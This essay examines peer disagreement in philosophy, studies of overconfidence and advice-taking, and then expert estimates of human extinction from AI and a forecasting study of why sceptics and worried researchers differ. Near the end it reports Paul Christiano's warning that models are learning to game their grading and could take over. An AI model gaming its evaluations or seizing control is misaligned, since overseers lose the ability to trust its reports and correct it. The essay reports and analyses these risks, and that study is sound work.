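In a note, Bogardus concedes that you can remember the comparison without presupposing that it was accurate. But he worries that if you have to set aside only the accuracy of your reasoning, you will sometimes be able to hold firm when you should give way. He doesn't develop the worry, but you might, for example, describe your sum as a valid deduction from the figures on the bill. That is a fact about your reasoning, and since valid deductions from true premises are never wrong, it would let you dismiss the answer of $45. Christensen rules this out by requiring you to set aside whether your evidence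 supports your conclusion.

If you know which methods you and your friend use, you can estimate how likely it is that she is the one who is wrong, without knowing what either of you said or how much the meal cost. Suppose you always compare surprising figures with the total, and the comparison misleads you once in 10,000 dinners. Your friend makes the same comparison, equally reliably, at half of all dinners. At the other half she relies on mental arithmetic, which gives her an impossible figure once in 100 dinners. Over a million dinners, you would be wrong about whether a figure was possible 100 times, and she would be wrong 5,050 times. So when the two of you disagree about that, you should be about 98% confident that she is wrong.

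Bogardus also considers a case in which you know that your friend did compare $450 with the total and that it looked fine to her. He thinks you may still dismiss her answer, although you can no longer say that you used a better method. With the figures above, she makes the comparison at 500,000 dinners, and each of you would be wrong at 50 of them, so you should be only 50% confident in your answer. This objection succeeds against the explanation Christensen gave in 2007. Christensen later appealed to personal information, which gives you another reason to trust your own answer, but only if you know more about your own sobriety and sincerity than about hers.

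Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, stipulates instead that nobody at the table compares the $450 answer with the whole bill, and thinks you may still dismiss it. But without that comparison, it is hard to see what would make $450 seem absurd. Fakhri thinks you should weigh your reasons for regarding your friend as a peer against your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake, and revise your belief only if they are about equally strong. If you say $46 and she says $460, your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake are much stronger. This gives the right verdicts, but it doesn't explain why a correct calculation of $46 isn't also a strong reason for thinking $44 is a mistake.

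Christensen argues that everyone who accepts the ordinary verdict has to set some reasoning aside. Suppose you and a friend are splitting a bill of $71.20, and you agree to add 20% and round each share up to the next dollar. Each share is then certain to be $43, however prone people are to slips. If you gave the mathematics its full weight, you could ignore your friend's answer of $45 and your own long history of mistakes in mental arithmetic. Anyone who thinks you should lose confidence must therefore give the mathematics less than its full weight. This is a strong argument against rejecting Independence altogether, but it doesn't establish how much reasoning you have to set aside.

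### When each of you finds the other's answer insane

Elga lets you dismiss an answer that strikes you as insane, because you would have expected to be right in such circumstances. He then considers a case where your friend says your answer strikes her as equally insane, and where the two of you have settled many similar disputes, with each of you having to admit being wrong about half the time. Elga concludes that you should think she is as likely to be right as you are, and he finds this plausible.

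Bogardus finds it "deeply implausible" that you need grounds independent of your own reasoning to dismiss the other person's answer. Suppose you calculate that each diner owes $43 and your friend says $450. He argues that her answer is obviously false, so you may dismiss it regardless of what she thinks of $43 and how your earlier disputes turned out.

Elga's history of disputes is hard to imagine at a restaurant. You would have had to discover repeatedly that a figure you thought was more than the whole bill was the correct share. That could happen if you often missed a digit when you read the total, but then you would have good reason to doubt your reading of tonight's total, even though a share still can't be more than the bill. Bogardus's verdict is convincing for people with a normal history, who almost never get this comparison wrong, but in Elga's case you don't have that history.

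Suppose you have settled 40 such disputes and turned out to be wrong in 20. If you had been 99% confident each time, you would have expected to be wrong in one at most. Bogardus could reply that in those 20 disputes, you only seemed to see that her answer was false. But that felt the same to you as tonight's dispute does, so the feeling gives you little reason to expect a better result.

Bogardus has a stronger case if the earlier disputes were about something else, such as long multiplications, where an answer that looks implausible can turn out to be right. Having been wrong in half of those disputes is little evidence about whether you can compare a share with a total. Elga could agree if the circumstances of the disagreement may include the fact that her figure is larger than the total, but it is unclear whether they may. He allows only circumstances that you can take into account without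 thinking through the disputed question, and comparing $450 with the total is at least part of thinking it through.

The table compares the main views. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow from a view, but its defender did not state them about that case.

| | $45 after a quick sum | $450 | $45 after careful checking by both | $450, when each finds the other's answer insane and the record is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
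| Lackey | Revise substantially | Hold firm | Hold firm | Give way, because the record cancels your advantage (inferred) |
| Christensen | About equal confidence | Hold firm | Mostly hold firm | About equal confidence (inferred) |
| Elga | Equal confidence | Favour your own answer | Depends on what you expected beforehand (inferred) | Equal confidence |
| Kelly | Lose confidence, especially if you have forgotten the steps (inferred) | Hold firm | Hold firm if you calculated correctly (inferred) | Hold firm if you really recognise that $450 is impossible (inferred) |
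| Bogardus | Equal weight | Hold firm | Equal weight if you still think she is as reliable (inferred) | Hold firm |
| Vavova | Lose confidence | Hold firm | Depends on what you expected beforehand (inferred) | Lose confidence (inferred) |

### The bootstrapping argument

In Elga's main argument for the equal weight view, you and a friend judge horse races and never learn the results. If you disagreed about 100 two-horse races and were 70% confident in your pick each time, you should be more than 99.99% confident that you were right about most of them.

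Elga modelled this argument on an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. If your colour vision is reliable, you can look at a red wall and come to know that it is red. You also know that it looked red to you, so you can count this as a success for your colour vision. After doing the same with many walls, you could conclude that your colour vision is reliable, though you have only checked it against itself. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most would agree that the reasoning is flawed.

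Fakhri objects that Elga assumes, without defending it, that if what you saw is evidence that Horse A won, it is also evidence that you are a reliable judge. But Elga doesn't need a special principle to get his result. You know that you picked Horse A and your friend picked Horse B, so if you are 70% confident that Horse A won, you have to be 70% confident that you were right and she was wrong. Over 100 races, those opinions add up to a belief that you have the better record.

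The philosopher David Enoch accepts some bootstrapping as legitimate. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) explains his position using two copy editors who count the mistakes in the same article and get 76 and 70. If you got 76, you can't help starting from your own beliefs. As you see it, you are comparing the fact that there are 76 mistakes with your colleague's belief that there are 70. So you may count the disagreement as her mistake and lower your opinion of her more than of yourself. Enoch thinks that if you could trust yourself only as far as your record supports, you would end up a sceptic, and he would rather allow bootstrapping.

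Justin replies that you can trust your abilities while knowing that they sometimes fail, and still take a disagreement seriously. You already knew that you might make a mistake, but the disagreement shows that one of you has made one. This seems right, and it lets you keep using your own judgment without counting every disagreement in your favour.

Dismissing extreme answers can look like bootstrapping too, because if you count every figure like $450 as your friend's mistake, after a few such dinners you will conclude that she is more careless than you are. Elga objects to such conclusions only when you have no earlier reason to think that you are the better judge. If you already know that comparing an answer with the total rarely misleads people, you have a reason to blame her for these disagreements, and you can learn from them that she is careless.

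Kelly had argued that you could learn from a term of disagreements that a fellow student was not your peer. Christensen replies with an example about almanacs to show how earlier knowledge can make this inference legitimate. Suppose you know that your almanac is 98% accurate. Of every 100 other almanacs, 99 are just as good, but one is only 1% accurate because its publisher did no research. A stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a yes-or-no question. If almanacs make their mistakes independently, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to 60%. After a second contradiction, your confidence in each of your almanac's two answers should be 93%. After 17 in a row, it should be above 99.9%, because the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs. You can conclude this just by comparing the two books because you knew from the start that yours was a good one.

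The bootstrapping argument is stronger against someone who relies only on how absurd an answer seems. Suppose that you and your friend have another 100 disputes in which each finds the other's answer insane, and you never settle them. If you are entitled to be 99% confident each time, you should conclude that you were right in about 99 of them, even though you were wrong in half of the disputes you did settle. So the argument counts against Bogardus's verdict on Elga's case, but not against dismissing an answer of $450 at a normal dinner.

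### How much you have to set aside

Christensen points out that you must set aside more than your final answer. Otherwise you could dismiss your friend's answer of $45 by arguing, "Before rounding, our shares are $42.87, so $45 must be wrong." But if your friend agrees about the $42.87 and still insists that each of you owes $45, you may use the steps you both accept. Christensen tentatively suggests that you need to set aside only the disputed reasoning.

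Justin makes a similar proposal. His paper is partly a reply to Dixon, who wrote in 2024 that there was "no hope" for conciliationism because it seems to require its own defenders to suspend judgment about it. In one of Justin's cases, adapted from Kelly, a copy editor, Rory, hears her colleague Max say that the Black Death never happened. She regards Max as her equal on well-known history. Kelly had argued that Independence would stop her from using her overwhelming evidence against him. Justin replies that she has to set aside only the common knowledge on which they are equals, so she may still use a magazine article she has read about the plague.

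This is an odd reason for dismissing Max, because Rory could dismiss him just as easily without the article. Justin acknowledges that his principle seems to give the wrong answer if Max has read the article too. The principle is also hard to apply to the restaurant case. You and your friend are equals at splitting bills, and comparing a share with the total is part of splitting a bill, so you might have to set that comparison aside. Christensen's explanation works better in both cases. Rory can suppose that Max is joking or has lost a bet, whether or not Max has read the article.

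Setting aside your reasoning would sometimes leave you with no opinion of the other person. Elga suspects that this happens when a friend denies that 1+1=2. He points out that you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside what the tabloids say. But you can't say what you would think of her if you set aside your beliefs that the Earth exists and that humans have bodies, because then you couldn't even say whether Hollywood exists.

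Whether you can set your own reasoning aside hardly matters with 1+1=2, since a friend who denies it is probably joking. It matters more in politics and ethics. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she will expect Beth to be wrong about it. She doesn't regard Beth as a peer on the question, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could judge Beth by her training and record in mathematics, neither of which depends on the answer.

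Elga uses this case to answer the charge that his equal weight view would leave people with no opinions on controversial matters. One might object that Ann is relying on her own opinions about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes. Perhaps Ann should treat these issues as one large question and set aside all her reasoning about it. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is on that question. Ann may admire Beth's judgment of mathematics or films, but to decide whether someone with those abilities is likely to be right about ethics, she would have to draw on the moral views she has just set aside. So the equal weight view has no definite implication for the larger dispute.

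This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that Ann may stay confident. If the view doesn't settle what Ann should do, it supports neither holding firm nor giving way, and Beth is in the same position. Elga also accepts that if their only political disagreements were about abortion and a few related issues, Ann would have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. He thinks his view requires far more deference than most people show.

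Christensen doubts that Ann would be left with no opinion of Beth, because she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He adds that the pressure to revise seems to weaken gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain by saying that at some point there is no longer a fact about what Ann thinks of Beth.

He proposes that you should revise your belief to the extent that you have good grounds, apart from the dispute, for regarding the other person as your equal in knowledge and reasoning. When a dispute widens, you usually have fewer such grounds, so less reason to revise. He rejects the stricter rule that you must revise unless you have good reason, apart from the dispute, to think that you are the better judge. Suppose a man in a foil hat tells you that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis, whose face he saw in a waffle, told him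 that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes so many of your beliefs that you would have almost nothing left to show that you are saner than he is, so the stricter rule would require you to take him seriously.

Christensen's rule probably requires Ann to lower her confidence somewhat, though less than she would in a disagreement over a restaurant bill. The rule also has the uncomfortable consequence that people who are wrong about nearly everything will have little reason to revise, because their critics will dispute most of what they believe.

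Christensen doesn't claim to have settled how much to set aside, and he told the interviewer Richard Marshall that he had no formulation of Independence he was happy with. He described a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair complicated thinking. She can distrust the calculation and still trust the simpler thought that she had better keep to her flight plan. But if she learned that a drug had distorted all her thinking, including her thinking about how to cope with it, she would have nothing left to rely on. Christensen said "It beats me" about what it would be rational to believe in that situation. Ann's case lies somewhere between these two, since setting aside her views on the whole cluster would remove much of her moral outlook but leave the rest of her reasoning intact. Christensen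 returns to evidence about one's own reliability in a 2026 book, *Judging One's Own Case*, which is listed on Brown University's *David Christensen*.

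## How often people are right when they are almost certain

Nearly every explanation of why you may dismiss the $450 figure depends on how often people are wrong when something looks obvious to them. Philosophers have mostly assumed these error rates or invented them for examples, but psychologists have measured some of them.

### Answers that people call certain

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions and then said how likely each answer was to be right. When people gave a probability of 1.00, they were wrong about 20% of the time.

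People who said "100%" seem to have meant it literally. The overconfidence appeared with several kinds of question and several ways of answering, and participants were willing to risk money on their claims to be certain.

Even if you are right only 80% of the time when you feel certain, your certainty is some evidence that you are right. Suppose you are certain of your answer to a yes-or-no question, and a friend who is only mildly confident gives the opposite one. She is right 60% of the time at that level of confidence, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You should then be about 73% confident that she is wrong, compared with 98.5% if you were right 99% of the time when certain.

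The 20% error rate depends on how hard the questions are. People tend to be most overconfident about hard questions, while on easy ones the overconfidence can disappear or even turn into underconfidence, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The results also depend on how the questions are chosen. Many people asked whether Rome or New York is further north will pick New York because its winters are colder, but the answer is Rome. Cold winters are a good guide to latitude for most pairs of cities, so it's reasonable to rely on them, but a quiz full of such exceptions will make almost anyone look overconfident.

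This is a fair objection to applying the 20% figure to everything people feel sure of. But it is less reassuring in a disagreement, because the questions people dispute are not a random sample either. As Vavova argued, unexpected disagreement suggests that the evidence is less clear than you thought. So if a well-informed person contradicts you, you have a reason to suspect that the question is one of the misleading ones.

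### How people weigh distant advice

In experiments on advice-taking, people make an estimate, see someone else's, and then give a final estimate. Researchers usually ask for quantities such as calories, dates or distances. As *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* explains, this lets them measure how much weight people give the advice, as a percentage. If you first say 100, see 140 and change your answer to 110, you have given the advice a weight of 25%.

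Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 events from the previous 300 years, then showed them one estimate for each event, drawn at random from those of 50 other people. The students earned a bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. On average they gave the advice a weight of 27% in their final answers, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than 50%.

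Since the adviser was a randomly chosen peer, giving both estimates equal weight would have been a sensible starting point. In Yaniv's sample question, someone dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then hears an adviser's estimate of 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so each estimate is off by nearly 40 years, but their average is off by less than two. Averaging often helps, even when your adviser knows no more than you do, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

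Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Knowing your own reasons doesn't make them better than reasons you haven't heard. The personal information that Lackey and Christensen appeal to is different, because if you know you are sober, for example, you are less likely to be wrong.

Yaniv also compared near, intermediate and far advice, and found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) objected in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* that three broad categories could hide a more complicated pattern. They ran six experiments in which a total of 344 participants estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods, or the dates of events in German history. A computer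 generated the advice, though participants thought it came from other people. The advice differed from their own estimate by 5% to 75% or more in most experiments, and by up to 150% in some.

Suppose you first estimate a distance at 1,000 km. On the curve that Schultze and colleagues fitted to all six experiments, the typical responses would be roughly these:

| Advice you hear | Distance from your estimate | Weight you give it | How far you move |
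|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 km | 5% | 15% | less than 10 km |
| 1,640 km | 64% | 32% | about 200 km |
| 2,500 km | 150% | 27% | about 400 km |

The weight people give to advice rises with its distance from their own estimate, peaks when the advice is about 64% away, and then falls slightly. The fall was statistically significant in only three of the six experiments, and more distant advice did not make people move a shorter distance in any of them. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports a curved relationship that varied with the other cues people had.

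Advice very close to people's own estimates had little weight because they usually ignored it. In the first experiment, they kept their original estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it. But they also became more confident in that estimate, as though the adviser had agreed with them. The increase in confidence disappeared once the advice was more than about 35% to 40% away from their estimate.

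Your friend's $45 is less than 5% away from your $43, so in these experiments it would count as very near advice. Yet Christensen thinks it should roughly halve your confidence. Both can be right, because nobody expects to guess a distance to the kilometre, so another estimate within 5% of yours is close enough to confirm it. But two people who do a sum correctly will get the same figure, so a gap of any size means at least one of them made a mistake.

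The experiments reveal much less about an answer like $450, which is about 950% above $43. Schultze and colleagues also tried to avoid absurd advice. If the computer calculated a distance below 25 km or above 7,500 km in the first experiment, it showed a more believable figure instead, and the researchers left those trials out of the analysis. They add that their results can't establish how much weight people should give to advice, because the computer calculated the advice from each participant's own estimate. Advice close to the estimate was therefore no evidence that the estimate was right.

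### Whether ignoring distant advice improves accuracy

Researchers need to use real opinions to test whether people are right to discount distant ones. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky had 170 students date 24 historical events and then showed them two, four or eight estimates from other students. Participants kept their first estimate in nearly 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of first estimates were exactly right. Still, seeing two other estimates reduced their average error from 70.4 years to 51.7.

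Yaniv and Milyavsky then worked out how accurate the participants would have been if they had followed various simple rules. The table gives the average error in years.

| | Two other estimates | Four other estimates | Eight other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Participant's final estimate | 51.7 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of all the estimates, including your own | 46.9 | 42.8 | 40.7 |
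| Average after dropping the one furthest from your own | 55.3 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Average after dropping the one furthest from the group | 48.9 | 41.2 | 38.0 |
| Median | 46.1 | 41.1 | 36.9 |

With only two other estimates, dropping the one furthest from your own is a poor rule. Dropping the one furthest from the group also leaves two estimates to average, but the error is more than six years smaller because the estimate dropped may be your own. With eight other estimates, dropping the one furthest from yours does no harm, but dropping the one furthest from the group works better.

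Participants who saw four or eight estimates behaved most like people who drop the ones furthest from their own, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming. In a second experiment, 75 participants saw one near and one far estimate for each question, both generated by a computer from their first answers. In a regression, their own estimate had a weight of 0.49, the near one 0.37 and the far one 0.16. The far estimate's weight was 0.10 among participants who knew more about the subject and 0.23 among those who knew less. Another measure suggested that far estimates influenced the less knowledgeable group more than this, so the tendency to discount far estimates is clearer among people who knew the subject well.

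People discount outliers even when they have no opinion of their own to protect. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion in a small set. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe one task from this research in which participants combined forecasts of the next day's temperature in unnamed British places and relied heavily on dropping the outliers. This is often sensible, because wild estimates are more common than a bell curve would predict and are usually wrong. If one estimate in ten is wild, a set of four has about a 34% chance of containing at least one.

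Dropping the estimate furthest from the group also satisfies Independence, since you don't need to know which estimate is yours. Suppose your three other friends at the restaurant work out their shares separately and get $43, $43 and $45. You could then dismiss $450 without relying on your own arithmetic. If only you and one friend have done the sum, the two answers are equally far from their midpoint, so you can't use distance to choose which to drop. You need other evidence, such as the total on the bill.

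People also seem to underuse large numbers of advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. That would be a serious mistake with the 17 expert calculators in Christensen's example, whose errors were independent. It matters less when advisers share the same sources and biases. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, the median of nine estimates was only about nine years more accurate than the median of three.

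These results count against discounting an estimate merely because it is far from yours, at least on questions like these. They don't count against dismissing the $450 answer, because you can check that answer against the total on the restaurant bill, and students guessing the date of a historical event have no similar check.

### How extreme beliefs affect judgments of other people

On Elga's view, you may take into account how absurd the other person's answer seems to you. That impression is a good guide only if it comes from the answer itself and not from how extreme your own opinion is. *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, by Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, tests what makes people feel that someone disagrees with them.

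In one study, 238 adults in the United States each rated three statements about science, religion, politics or morality from definitely false (0) to definitely true (100). For each statement, participants then saw the ratings of four other people, which the researchers had generated to cover the whole scale. They said how much they disagreed with each person and, knowing only that one rating, judged the person's competence, warmth and bias, among other things.

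Oktar and colleagues found that a statistical model using both the gap between opinions and how extreme people's own ratings were predicted their judgments of disagreement much better than a model using the gap alone. The better model allowed the same gap to count for more when the participant's own opinion was further from the midpoint. For example, someone at 75 could disagree more with someone at 100 than someone at 50 does with someone at 75, even though both gaps are 25 points. This model also better predicted whether participants would regard the other person as biased, cold or incompetent.

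The evidence on incompetence is somewhat indirect, because participants said whether people who shared their view would think the person competent, not whether they themselves thought so. People may also have good reason to consider more than the gap between their views. Oktar and colleagues point out that someone with an extreme view on vaccination may expect to disagree with a moderate about personal autonomy and public health as well. Elga's Ann similarly takes Beth's views on souls and rights into account.

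Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about the feeling that someone's opinion on questions like these is absurd. If your own opinion is extreme, another person's may seem more outrageous to you than an equally distant opinion would seem to a moderate. Someone at the opposite extreme will have the same problem with you, so finding each other's opinions absurd may not help either of you work out who is wrong.

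*Extremists are more confident* (Heinzelmann and Tran, 2022) reports five studies in which people with more extreme beliefs tended to be more certain that those beliefs were correct. Heinzelmann and Tran advise against treating a speaker's certainty as evidence for what she says, arguing that this would give extreme opinions an unfair advantage. But the correlation doesn't show that extreme beliefs are false more often than moderate ones. For example, the belief that 2+2=4 is as extreme as a belief can be, and people are right to be certain of it.

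To tell whether certainty is misplaced, you need questions with known answers. Popular Science's *People with extreme political views have trouble thinking about their own thinking* describes an experiment with 381 people, which the researchers repeated with another 417. Participants completed a political questionnaire, judged which of two clusters contained more dots, and rated their confidence, with a cash incentive to rate it accurately. Those with radical views, on the left or the right, chose the correct cluster about as often as moderates, but were more likely to remain confident when they were wrong.

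A radical and a moderate in this experiment are equally good at comparing clusters of dots, but the moderate's doubts are a better sign that she has made a mistake. If the two disagree, the moderate shouldn't give way just because the radical is more confident. This doesn't mean that radicals are worse judges of politics, since judging politics is very different from comparing dots.

*The Unthinking or Confident Extremist?* reports three studies, with 6,767 participants in total, in which political extremists' estimates were less influenced than moderates' by figures that the experimenters had supplied beforehand. In one of the studies, this resistance was linked to the belief that their own political views were superior. Resisting a figure is a mistake if the figure comes from someone who is as likely to be right as you are, but not if it carries little information.

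### Questions with and without a quick check

You can check one person's share of a restaurant bill by comparing it with the total, and check a sum by doing it again. Someone who confidently misremembers a fact in a quiz often has only the same memory to check it against. So the finding that people are wrong about 20% of the answers they call certain is no reason to think they are wrong nearly as often about whether a share is larger than the whole bill. Being reliable at that comparison also doesn't show that you are reliable on general-knowledge questions.

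Forecasts can't be checked right away, but people can learn from how they turn out. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. If a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on only 70 of them, she has reason to lower her estimates.

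Even with good feedback, it is hard to confirm that you are right as often as near-certainty requires. To be reasonably sure that you are wrong less than once in 1,000 times, you would need about 3,000 right answers in a row, because someone who was wrong exactly once in 1,000 times would have only a 5% chance of such a run. At one restaurant bill a week, that would take nearly 58 years. For comparing shares with totals, you can also draw on the experience of everyone else who has split a bill, since a mistake that large usually comes to light when people pay.

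A forecaster of an unprecedented event has no comparable experience to draw on, but she can build up a record on related questions that resolve sooner, as some people who make forecasts about AI do. Suppose she has called 200 such answers nearly certain and has been right every time. She can be 95% confident only that her error rate on those questions is below about 1.5%. Even if the unprecedented event is no harder to predict, she can't tell from this record whether she is right 99% or 99.99% of the time.

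## What the extreme estimates of extinction from AI say and why they differ

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* earlier listed his estimate as less than 0.01%. On these figures, Yampolskiy puts the odds at about 10,000 to 1 in favor of extinction, and LeCun puts them at least that high against it.

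### What the figures refer to

People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some estimate the chance of doom by a particular date, and some assume that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

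Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction at 99.99% if superintelligence is created, according to *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. He argues that a lower intelligence can't indefinitely control or predict a far greater one. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 99.9%. Asia Business Daily's *99.9% Chance of Human Extinction Within 100 Years* reports his argument that our survival depends on whether people can write highly complex software without bugs for the next century.

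A fairly small yearly risk can produce a figure like that. If each year brought an independent 7% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 99.9%. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the chance over a century would be 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate. People agree that complex software has bugs, but they dispute how often a bug in a powerful AI system would kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

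TechRadar gives another figure for Yampolskiy, 99.999999%, which leaves a chance of avoiding extinction about 100,000 times smaller than 99.9% does. Since even 200 correct forecasts in a row can't distinguish 99% from 99.99%, the extra nines probably reflect only how sure he feels.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a different assumption. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that he told The Times the chance of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue. He was not predicting that they would continue. Soares and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, put a similar condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

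LeCun rejects the fear of extinction unconditionally. In May 2026 he called it "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

These conditions can account for much of the gap. Someone who accepts Yampolskiy's 99.99% but thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century should put the chance of extinction this century at no more than about 50%, leaving aside other ways AI might kill everyone. To get down to 0.01%, they would have to think the chance of superintelligence being built was only one in 10,000. Anyone who thinks it is more likely than that and still gives 0.01% must also disagree with Yampolskiy about what superintelligence would do.

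Most published estimates fall well within these extremes. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But he told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, would say only that the chance is "not zero".

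In *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, Altchek compared Yampolskiy's 2024 estimate with a figure of 5% from a survey of 2,700 AI researchers. The podcaster Lex Fridman said that most AI engineers he talks to put the chance that AI will eventually kill off humanity between 1% and 20%. So Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates are both far from those of most of their colleagues.

A warning can also sound extreme without giving a high chance of extinction. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Three years is much shorter than the century in Yampolskiy's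 estimate, but Christiano gave no percentage in that warning, and an AI could take control and leave people alive.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has brought together people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI to try to find out why they hold their estimates.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts in various fields debated with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world affairs. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for AI risk, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also debating a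 dozen other questions.

The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

They recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved them.

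Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them put questions to outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the dispute.

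Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
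| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species have died out since humans appeared.

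Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group had. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics, so the study was a better test of whether long exposure to the other side would change sceptics' minds.

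Nobody in the study came close to Yampolskiy's figure. At the start, the most worried participant gave 65%, while the least worried gave one in a billion, far below LeCun's 0.01%. The study is therefore better evidence of why people give figures near zero than of why they give figures near 99%.

### How the gap changes with the question

The same participants also answered questions about less extreme outcomes and longer periods. The table gives each group's median and the ratio between the medians. The "bad outcomes" are AI causing extinction, halving the population, or lowering people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

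| Event | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
| Deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | about 5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Much of the disagreement is about how bad things will get and how soon. The concerned group put nearly all the danger in this century. They gave a 3% chance that one of the bad outcomes would first occur in the next century and a 1% chance that it would first occur in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20%. Several sceptics didn't think of themselves as relaxed about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

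The estimates over 1,000 years agree closely partly because they group very different outcomes together. Someone who expects AI to make people miserable and someone who expects it to kill them can give the same total. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked specifically whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% and 12%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, they were 0.03% and 0.5%.

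The groups did agree that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, will probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen.

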